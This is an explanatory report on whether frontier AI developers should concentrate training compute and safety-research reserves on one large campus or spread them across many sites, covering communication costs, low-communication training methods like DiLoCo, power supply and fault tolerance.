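# Concentrating or Spreading Frontier AI Training Compute and Safety Reserves

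## What can a developer concentrate or spread?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a data explorer from the research organisation Epoch AI, the five US developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Their main input is compute, which means both the chips, power and networks that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation these deliver.

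A developer can concentrate its compute on one very large campus or spread it across many smaller ones. It can also keep the chips for its safety research beside the chips that train its models or put them elsewhere. Land and electricity weigh heavily in these decisions, but the layout also affects how easily a thief can copy a model, how much a single fire or missile destroys, what a regulator can see, and whether safety researchers get chips when they need them.

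### Inside a training cluster

A training cluster is a large number of AI chips on one fast network, all working on the same model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google uses its own design, the TPU. They sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives its power draw as about 140 kW in the company's newest buildings. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses 10 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Companies pack the chips this tightly, despite the heat, because they exchange data constantly and every metre of cable adds delay. Microsoft built its Atlanta data centre on two storeys partly to keep the cables short.

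They mostly exchange corrections to the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model, which is why thieves want them. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each group of chips gets a copy of the model and a share of the training data, and works out how the weights should change to fit that share. The groups then combine their changes, apply the same update to every copy, and start the next batch.

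If all the chips make this exchange at every step, the training is synchronous, and the slowest part, or a missing one, holds up the rest. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one bottleneck leaves the other GPUs idle. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one more, so the cluster loses 20% of its time to communication.

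### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

Pretraining fits this description best. The model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and training corrects the model after each round of predictions, so the chips never go long without exchanging updates.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, often at great length, and its weights change only after a scoring rule has graded the attempts. Kryś and colleagues say that the passes that generate text can easily outnumber the passes that update weights by 1000 to 1. A developer can therefore split the work between a trainer, which needs the fast network, and machines that only generate answers. Those machines can be in another building or another state, as long as they receive updated weights occasionally.

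Delivering the weights is the difficult part. *ROSE* (2026), which describes a system that borrows chips from user-facing services for RL, reports that a plain transfer between clusters can take up to 145 seconds, and longer as models grow. *TensorHub* (2026) includes a test with trainers in one data centre and answer-writing chips in another. When the machines no longer each had to fetch the weights over the slow link, a full training step fell from 68 to 60 seconds. The test used a small model, with 9 billion weights, so it shows that the arrangement works but is weaker evidence of how much time it would add for frontier models.

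Serving users is the easiest workload to spread across sites, because each request can be handled independently and distance adds little delay. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Epoch AI estimates that even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds.

A developer may need to keep less of its compute in one place than talk of giant training runs suggests. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the three companies it compared. Much of the rest goes to experiments. A big run may still need a very large cluster while it lasts, but a developer can move much of its other work elsewhere without slowing that run.

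### How large the sites are

A site here means one data centre campus, which may hold several buildings, with its own power supply and boundary. Epoch AI counts sites in nearly the same way, using the rule of thumb that a site's buildings lie less than 10 km apart. It uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's IT power, which is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to that figure.

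The top of the list changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that campus, in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 MW in August 2026, and it was still the largest in September. During October the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, grew from 910 to 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and it took first place in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) on 6 November. The overview of the database, which appears to be later still, has Colossus 2 back in front:

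| Site | Owner | Users | IT power | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 769,000 |

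An H100 equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that first shipped in 2022. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute because its chips deliver less performance per megawatt.

The order of the two largest sites is uncertain, because their estimated power differs by a factor of 1.2 and Epoch AI says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A training run may also use only part of a site, since a company can divide a campus among many jobs and several customers.

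The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at about 2.26 GW. In *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, Deutscher (2026) reported a lease for a campus several times that size. For comparison, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power in total.

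### Chips, weights, control and the safety reserve

"Spreading compute" can refer to at least four choices: where a developer puts its chips, where it stores full copies of the model weights, who owns and controls the machines, and where it keeps its safety reserve. The safety reserve is the compute that the developer sets aside, or has a right to use, for alignment research, evaluation, monitoring and incident response. A developer can spread in one of these four respects and concentrate in another, though they are not completely independent.

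Google has spread chips across multiple data centres while keeping ownership and control of them. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, describes training the largest of them this way on Google's own TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach, with synchronous training over several groups of 8,960 chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a "goodput" of 93% for that run, which means that 7% of its potential progress was lost to errors, failures and recovery. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the Gemini 2.5 facilities as nearby buildings, though Google has not published the distances. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are far apart, and Microsoft says that it chose distant locations because of land and power.

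Copies of the weights can spread even when training stays in one place. In *AuroraRL* (2026), a research design for RL, one well-equipped cluster does the training, while chips in several regions and clouds generate the answers. Each of those locations needs a working copy of the model. Only about 1% of the weights change at each step, so the trainer sends out just the changes, and the copies stay nearly current. Serving a model also spreads its weights, so the point holds even if no frontier developer uses this system. A company that runs its model in ten regions keeps copies of the weights in all ten.

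It is harder to spread chips across sites while keeping the weights in one place, because in pretraining the location of the chips largely determines the location of the weights. Data parallelism places a full copy of the model with each group of chips, so a developer that pretrains across ten sites in this way will normally have ten places from which someone could steal the weights.

Control of a single campus can be divided, as it is at Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares their use with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Such arrangements are common. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use chips that they rent from cloud companies. A laboratory may also lack access to chips that its parent company owns. Much of Google's compute is unavailable to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, because Google rents it out or gives it to other parts of the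 business. The owner of a cluster's chips and the company whose model runs on them may therefore both be said to control the cluster.

Control can spread much further than this. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one central body coordinates a run over several distant clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of participants contributes compute and nobody is in charge. They give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training and INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralised training. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, with volunteers' chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Kryś and colleagues add that no project was yet *fully* decentralised in 2025.

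Distributed and decentralised runs both use low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo, in which sites train alone for many steps between exchanges of updates. A government that wants to halt a distributed run can contact the developer, but a truly decentralised run has no one in charge to contact.

The subject here is distributed training by one developer that decides where its own work runs. The literature does not use "distributed" and "decentralised" consistently. Epoch AI writes "decentralized" for a single company's run over 23 sites, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. Having three users does not make Colossus 2 decentralised, since they share a campus and do not pool their chips for one model.

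### A developer with 1 GW

To illustrate the safety reserve, suppose here and in the later calculations that a developer has 1 GW of IT power, roughly what New Carlisle has now. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2, scaled up slightly, implies a capital cost of about $38 billion, and similar chips would provide about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The developer can put everything on one campus or build ten 100 MW sites.

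By Epoch AI's figures, each of those ten sites would have about 120,000 H100 equivalents. That is small by the standards of late 2026, but more than the 100,000 that gave Colossus 1 the world record in September 2024.

The developer reserves 10% of its compute, or 100 MW, for safety work. With ten sites, it could dedicate one site to safety work, which concentrates the reserve while the chips are spread, or it could reserve 10 MW at each site. With one campus, it could set aside a 100 MW building, or assign no particular chips and rely on a pre-emption right, a rule that lets safety work displace other jobs anywhere on the campus. Each option reserves the same amount of compute, but a power cut, a theft or a commercial deadline would affect safety work differently in each.

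These numbers are assumptions. The ten per cent figure keeps the arithmetic easy and is not any actual company's policy. The probabilities of failure, theft and attack used for these sites in later calculations are also illustrative. Epoch AI estimates that no site passed 1 GW of IT power before October 2026, so there is no long record of losses to estimate real probabilities from. The calculations can show which assumptions matter, and how much one would have to change before a different layout became better.

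The developer has five goals, and they do not all favor the same arrangement. A single campus makes training faster, at least in pretraining, because its cables are short. Spreading across ten sites improves the chance of survival, provided that one cause cannot disable several at once.

Secrecy is less clear-cut because it covers both the weights and the existence of the project. Keeping the weights on one campus leaves only one perimeter to guard. But Epoch AI points out that cooling equipment makes large sites easy to find in satellite images, while its researchers have more trouble finding sites below about 100 MW. Hiding a project also conflicts with oversight, since inspectors may miss the same sites that a rival's analysts overlook.

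The fifth goal is to protect safety work, so that safety researchers get their compute even when other teams badly want it. Placing their chips beside the training cluster gives them quick access to the newest model, but the same outages can then interrupt their work, and managers looking for spare capacity may take their chips.

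## Can one training run be spread over distant sites, and at what cost?

Pretraining requires an exchange of updates at every step, and distance between sites slows that exchange. A developer can lay enough fibre-optic cable to keep the exchange fast, or change the training method so that the sites exchange less. The cable is expensive, but it costs far less than the data centres it connects. Changing the training method has worked in published experiments, though on models far smaller than those at the frontier.

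### One training step on ten sites

Suppose the developer with 1 GW pretrains a single model on its ten 100 MW sites, using data parallelism with one copy of the model at each site. It divides each batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing power. Each site uses its share to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight, showing how to change that weight so the model fits the text better. The sites exchange their gradients, average them and apply the average to every copy before the next batch begins.

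Within a site, the chips also divide up the model's layers and even individual matrix multiplications. That work needs much faster links, so it stays within the site. Only the gradients travel between sites, once per batch.

If every site sent its gradient to one central site, the cables there would be overloaded. The usual solution is to connect the sites in a ring and cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. Each piece travels round the ring, with every site adding its own contribution, and the finished sums then travel on until all the sites have them. When traffic flows both ways, each link carries roughly one model's worth of data per exchange, however many sites take part.

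The time needed to send data between sites has two main parts. The first is the signal's travel time, about 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre. The second is the time needed to transmit all the data, which depends on the size of the model and the capacity of the link. Adding more fibres between the sites shortens only the second part.

Slow connections make frequent data exchange impractical. A home internet line typically uploads at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (weights) over such lines, with an exchange after every batch, would take 5,000 years. Large companies use dedicated fibre instead.

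### Epoch AI's 10 GW example

Epoch AI worked out the requirements for a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre joining hypothetical data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Together the sites would draw 10 GW, including cooling, and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days, at 30% of their peak speed, the GPUs could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of AI training. That is about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

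The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any one token (a word or fragment of a word), and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as a stress test, since a real developer would use much of this compute for reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are easier to spread across sites.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
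| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time for each update | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Time allowed for the exchange | 5% of roughly 5 seconds | 250 ms |
| Signal delay | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 ms |
| Data on each link | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send the data | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 190 ms |
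| Total time for the exchange | 24 ms + 190 ms | about 215 ms |

The exchange fits with about 35 ms to spare. Even if all computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take at most five extra days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a site can start sending the gradients for the model's last layers while it is still calculating the others.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text in a batch barely improves the update. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues, which found that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens.

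If the 10 GW run had to use batches of that size, it would need about 32 million updates of 0.27 seconds each. Five per cent of each update's time is 14 ms, less than the signal delay alone. Meeting the target would then require a shorter ring or a different training method, however much cable was added.

A run of this size might not work anywhere. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP cannot be done efficiently with the technology of the time, because moving data within and between GPUs takes too long. The 10 GW run is two and a half times that size, and its designers assumed that engineers had already solved coordination inside each site. A single 10 GW campus would face the same limit, so the limit is more a reason to doubt the run's size than to doubt spreading it across sites.

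### What the network costs

Epoch AI estimates the network's cost at about $410 million. Digging costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre about $6,700, which comes to $290 million over 4,800 km. Switches, the machines that direct traffic at each site, add $120 million.

Epoch AI compares this with a construction cost of $90 billion, based on a price of about $12 million per megawatt. According to a footnote, the price is $11.7 million per megawatt of IT power, whereas the 10 GW also includes cooling and other overheads. Multiplying the price by the full 10 GW would therefore overstate the cost, at about $120 billion. Dividing 10 GW by the overhead factor of 1.35 leaves 7.4 GW of IT power, which would cost about $87 billion. The footnote gives 7.7 GW instead, which produces the $90 billion. The network would add less than half a per cent to any of these totals, and the racks of chips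 would cost another $150 billion.

But the network estimate is probably too low. It leaves out amplifiers, which Epoch AI considers a minor cost, and has no entry for transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers at 800 gigabits per second each. If they cost more than about $1,400 apiece, the network would exceed 1% of the construction cost. Even at $10,000 apiece, it would stay below 2% of the combined cost of buildings and racks.

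Actual company spending also suggests a higher figure. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's estimate, but Microsoft's network also serves cloud customers, and Patel did not say how much was for training.

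The same method can estimate the bandwidth needed by the developer with 1 GW. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chips, efficiency and the ratio of data to model size, a 100-day run would use about 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model of 26 trillion parameters. Each batch would take about 8 seconds, so a 5% overhead would allow about 390 ms for the exchange. On a ring of 4,800 km, finishing in that time would require links of about 1.1 petabits per second.

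At Epoch AI's prices, this network would cost about $270 million, or 0.7% of the developer's $38 billion. Digging accounts for more than 90% of the $270 million. Adding transceivers at an assumed $10,000 each would double the total.

Digging is most of the cost, so extra capacity in the same trench is fairly cheap, and the developer should probably aim for an overhead below 5%. Doubling the capacity would cost another $300 million, mostly for transceivers, and would reduce the overhead to about 2.6%, saving chip time worth up to $900 million. The upgrade therefore pays for itself if such runs take up more than about a third of the chips' working life. A developer might not reach that share, because final training runs have been a small part of research compute at the companies Epoch AI has studied.

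### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange over the internet takes 60 seconds. The chips work only 6% of the time if the sites exchange after every batch, but 97% of the time if they exchange after every 500 batches.

The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, because each is trained on different text. Simply averaging the copies after a long separation can produce a poor model. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this with two optimisers (rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights).

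During a round, each site trains alone for *H* steps with an ordinary "inner" optimiser. It then compares the shared weights it started from, θ, with the weights it has reached, θₘ. The difference, θ − θₘ, summarises everything the site learned in that round. The sites average these differences over all *M* sites:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

An "outer" optimiser then updates the shared weights, treating Δ as a gradient. Simply subtracting Δ would give the plain average of all the copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser adds momentum, so it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds, and its designers found that this greatly improves the model.

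DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of *H*, but it still sends the whole model at once at the end of each round, so the links must handle a large burst. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Both methods require the sites to keep pace with one another.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from a team at Google that lets each group of chips, called a learner, train at its own speed. A small central program collects one fragment of the model at a time from the learners that are ready, merges their versions and sends back the result. It can proceed with a single learner, but it waits briefly for others when there is time to spare, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. The team's experiments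 used 24 fragments and merged each one once every 24 steps.

This design makes training across distant sites more practical by reducing the traffic between them, and it also limits the damage when part of the system fails. The team simulated training a model of 5 billion parameters across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed links of 198 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 when it rounded the numbers it sent to 4 bits each.

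The team then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across the United States, at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), put the connections at 2 to 5 gigabits per second and the speed advantage at more than 20 times.

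That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the run, whereas a company would do so for a large one. The comparison is consistent with Epoch AI's example, in which data parallelism works over long distances because the sites have an enormous dedicated network.

Low-communication training might let the developer with 1 GW lease a pair of fibres in an existing cable instead of digging a trench and getting permits for it. Scaling up the team's simulation to a model of 26 trillion parameters suggests that the sites would need roughly 0.6 terabits per second between them. One pair of fibres can carry about 51 terabits per second, by Epoch AI's figures. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States has a great deal of unused "dark" fibre. The bandwidth estimate assumes, though, that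 the method works on a model thousands of times larger than the one in the simulation.

Sites that train at their own speed can also use different chips. A developer that builds ten sites over several years will probably have several generations of hardware, and in synchronous training the fastest chips would wait for the slowest. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's TPUs whose speeds differed by up to 18%, and added further random variation in speed. When every learner had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo raised this to 100% with almost the same average scores.

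Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. One experiment doubled the available chips from time to time while keeping the total amount of computing fixed. With the extra chips, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of its original time. Data parallelism took slightly longer than before, because it had to pause to bring in the new chips and then exchange gradients over greater distances.

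### Does the model get worse?

In most of Google's tests, any drop in scores was small. With eight learners and 9 billion parameters, the average score was 68.0 on language tests, against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. The image gap was wider at 5 billion parameters, 47.2 against 49.3. Douillard and colleagues regard the two methods as matching, which is fair for language but a little generous for images.

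More training data seems to improve Decoupled DiLoCo's results relative to data parallelism. At 2 billion parameters, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower than those trained with data parallelism after 26 billion tokens and slightly higher after 1.3 trillion. This is encouraging for frontier developers, who train on far more text.

The number of learners may be a problem for a developer with ten sites. When the researchers went from eight learners to 16, the average image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6, while the language score hardly changed. They expect larger models and more data to reduce this drop, but they made the comparison only on a 2-billion-parameter model. They also cite a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo produced a worse model than data parallelism, and further training did not close the gap.

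*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a larger model and over worse connections. The model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' chips linked by ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round.

Each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only its largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096 values, each rounded to 2 bits. Google's team had found that rounding to 2 bits ruined its model. Lidin and colleagues used a method that stores whatever a participant leaves out and adds most of it to the next round, so the information is delayed rather than lost. Together these measures made each transmission more than 146 times smaller.

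In a typical round, the chips computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier volunteer-trained model with 10 billion parameters.

Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the conventional way and released in 2023, scored 65.6% and 84.3%. Meta used different training text and nearly twice as many tokens, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method. It does show that training over the internet can produce a model about as good as a leading open model from three years earlier.

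Both projects are far below frontier scale. A common rule of thumb for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Google's largest published experiment with Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

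The newsletter Import AI (2025) described DiLoCoX, a DiLoCo variant that its designers said could pretrain a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over links of 1 gigabit per second. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of a run's scale, because compute also depends on how long the model trains.

### What developers have done

Frontier developers have been spreading training runs across buildings for years, but they publish little about the distances. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighbouring buildings that together drew between 20 and 200 MW. If the buildings were 10 km apart, a signal would take a twentieth of a millisecond to travel between them. Such a run shows that software can coordinate several large groups of chips, but it hardly tests the effects of distance.

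According to Kryś and colleagues, Gemini 1.5, like GPT-4.5, was trained across several data centres at unknown distances. The best documented long-distance case with conventional methods is Nvidia's May 2025 test, which Epoch AI says trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. A signal takes about 5 ms to cover that distance, so delay was unlikely to be the main obstacle with only two sites.

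Microsoft has gone further in construction, with plans for a network of large AI data centres, including its Fairwater sites, that can train models together across distant regions. It probably expects some large runs to outgrow a single campus, since it would otherwise have little reason to build such a network. Still, none of these cases is a documented frontier pretraining run completed across thousands of kilometres.

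Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that every connection adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and that long routes pass through more connections. The article concludes that the loss of efficiency must be substantial, since companies still pursue giant data centres even though they are difficult to power. That inference is weak because a single campus has other advantages that could explain the preference.

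### Finding the power

The main reason to use several sites is to get enough electricity. Power grids are built for the few hours of highest demand, so many plants stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI listed 23 plants with just over 10 GW of spare capacity in total, but the largest reserve, at the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, was about 800 MW. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be ready to supply data centres and uses them as a rough guide to the power available nearby.

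The grid has more spare capacity for customers who can reduce their demand at busy times. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, which found that the existing US grid could supply 76 GW of new data centres if they reduced their demand for about 22 hours a year. In synchronous training, a site that slows down would delay all the others unless the developer temporarily gave it a smaller share of each batch. Epoch AI thinks developers could make such adjustments in a spread-out run.

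Smaller grid connections may also arrive sooner. Epoch AI reports that US requests for 200 MW or more took over 55 months to process. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need only 120–150 MW with cooling. Ten applications of that size might therefore be faster than one large one, although the developer would need all ten approvals to reach full capacity. Dividing the project also makes it less vulnerable to local decisions. A pause on data-centre connections, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, could delay an entire campus in that state but only some of ten sites spread over several states.

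Electricity companies have reasons to prefer smaller customers. To serve a very large campus, they must invest heavily in new transmission lines, and they might not recover that money if demand for AI fell or the developer went bankrupt. They could more easily find new buyers for a few hundred megawatts in each of several regions than for the same total in one place. Large training clusters can also change their power use by hundreds of megawatts, which is harder for the local grid to balance when the whole load is at one site. Even the strongest US transmission corridors carry only 6–7 GW over long distances.

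A developer can avoid some of these limits by generating its own power, as the first stages of Colossus did. When Epoch AI examined plans for AI data centres, it knew of none that would generate more than 1 GW off the grid. Generating that much would itself require major infrastructure, such as a large gas pipeline.

### Why one campus is still attractive

A single campus avoids long-distance links, which can break and interrupt the run. It also simplifies scheduling work and saving checkpoints, the stored states from which a run can restart. The developer needs only one set of permits and one supply of skilled workers. With ten sites, it may have to deal with ten local authorities, and the fibre between them may need permission from every state it crosses. Epoch AI's 1% for the network does not include the time needed to get these approvals. A year's delay in permits would matter far more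 to most developers than five extra days of training.

A single campus is also more flexible. Any training method that works across distant sites will also work on one campus, but the reverse is not true. The growth of reinforcement learning currently favours spreading. But if a better method required constant communication between all the chips, a developer with one large campus could adopt it immediately, while a developer with ten small sites could use only a tenth of its chips for any one run.

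For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and to link distant ones only when they run out of better options. It predicted single sites of up to about 1 GW. For totals above 10 GW, it expected networks of sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Kryś and colleagues emphasize power shortages more, and expect them to keep pushing developers towards distributed training.

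The two largest campuses have passed 1 GW of IT power, which is above the lower end of Epoch AI's forecast. The data-centre company Crusoe says its Wyoming campus, which starts at 1.8 GW, could expand to 10 GW, and OpenAI has leased a campus of the same size. If those sites get their full power, developers will be able to do much larger training runs at a single site than Epoch AI expected.

A developer with 1 GW therefore does not yet need several sites to get enough power, provided it can find one good location. The case for ten sites depends on whether ten smaller power connections would be ready sooner than one large one, and on benefits unrelated to electricity.

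## Does spreading keep work going when a site fails?

Spreading a training run over ten sites keeps it going after a site fails only if the run can continue without that site. A synchronous run that needs every site stops whenever any one of them stops, so it will be interrupted more often on ten sites than on one campus. A run that can drop the failed site loses only a tenth of its speed. These results assume that sites fail independently, but Amazon's data centres in the Gulf did not in March 2026.

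### Ten sites at 99% availability

Suppose each of the developer's ten sites works 99% of the time, and outages at different sites are unrelated. All ten then work at once about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so a run that needs every site takes about 111 days to complete 100 days of training. A run that can continue on the remaining sites has 99% of its compute on average and finishes in about 101 days.

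| Layout | Time with full capacity | Average capacity | Time with no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Ten sites, run needs all | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Ten sites, run tolerates losses | 90% | 99% | practically none |

Even with software that tolerates site failures, ten sites provide no more compute on average than one campus if each site has the same availability as the campus. Failures are more frequent with ten sites, but each one slows training slightly instead of stopping it.

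Disasters follow the same pattern. If any site, large or small, has a 1% chance each year of a fire that closes it for a year, the developer with one site has a 1% chance of losing all its compute. With ten sites, it has a 9.6% chance of losing at least one and a 0.4% chance of losing two or more. The expected loss is the same, but a developer that could not survive a year without compute should prefer ten sites.

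### Chips fail far more often than sites

Most interruptions to training come from single components. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024, it used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, but automatic recovery kept effective training time above 90%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults that relays these figures.

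Newer clusters are more reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The 2024 run had about 3.8, if both used the usual eight GPUs per server. The recurring job's effective training time was 95–97%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

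Meta's list of 678 interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job includes 155 from GPU memory and only two from cooling. It has no category for the loss of a building. The developer would face these failures whether it used one campus or ten, so they are a reason to divide a run into parts that can fail separately, wherever those parts are.

The usual protection against failure is to save checkpoints and restart from the latest one. *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of recovery methods, lists several ways to speed this up, including keeping copies in other machines' memory and writing to disk in the background.

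Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If each save stops the run for *C* seconds, saves are *T* seconds apart and failures come every *M* seconds on average, the fraction of time lost is roughly:

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The second term arises because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*). If each save takes ten seconds and a failure occurs every three hours, the developer should save about every eight minutes and would lose 4% of its time. With a failure every 18 minutes, it should save about every two and a half minutes and would lose 14%, before counting restart time.

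Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes. Scaling up the failure rate on 32,000 GPUs in proportion would give one every 50 minutes, so failures may increase faster than the number of chips. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, so the comparison is uncertain.

Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. In Meta's synchronous system, all the GPUs must reconnect after a failure, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding a replacement for the failed machine can take another five minutes, though Meta shortens this by keeping a few spare GPUs on standby. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Altogether, a restart took up to ten minutes at the largest scale. If failures come every 18 minutes,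 ten-minute restarts leave only eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

Meta therefore divided the run into replicas, each with a full copy of the model on several thousand neighbouring GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts. The returning replica copies the current weights from the others while they work on the next step. It then contributes a gradient of zeros to that step's exchange, so it receives the same update as the others without affecting the total. This design reduced the stall from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80%. Meta measured the stall on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on model quality on only 256.

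### Training with whichever groups are ready

Decoupled DiLoCo is Google's method for letting groups of chips, called learners, train at their own speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested the method against simulated failures. A program randomly chose when each of up to 2.4 million simulated chips would fail, with each chip failing once a year on average.

The tests measured goodput, or useful training time:

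| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, unable to shrink after a failure | 72% | 38% | 27% |
| Data parallelism, able to continue on the remaining chips | 88% | 69% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% |

Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total have the same goodput as one group of 150,000, because each learner has 150,000 chips and a failure in one does not stop the others. In most of the tests with eight learners, at least one learner was always training.

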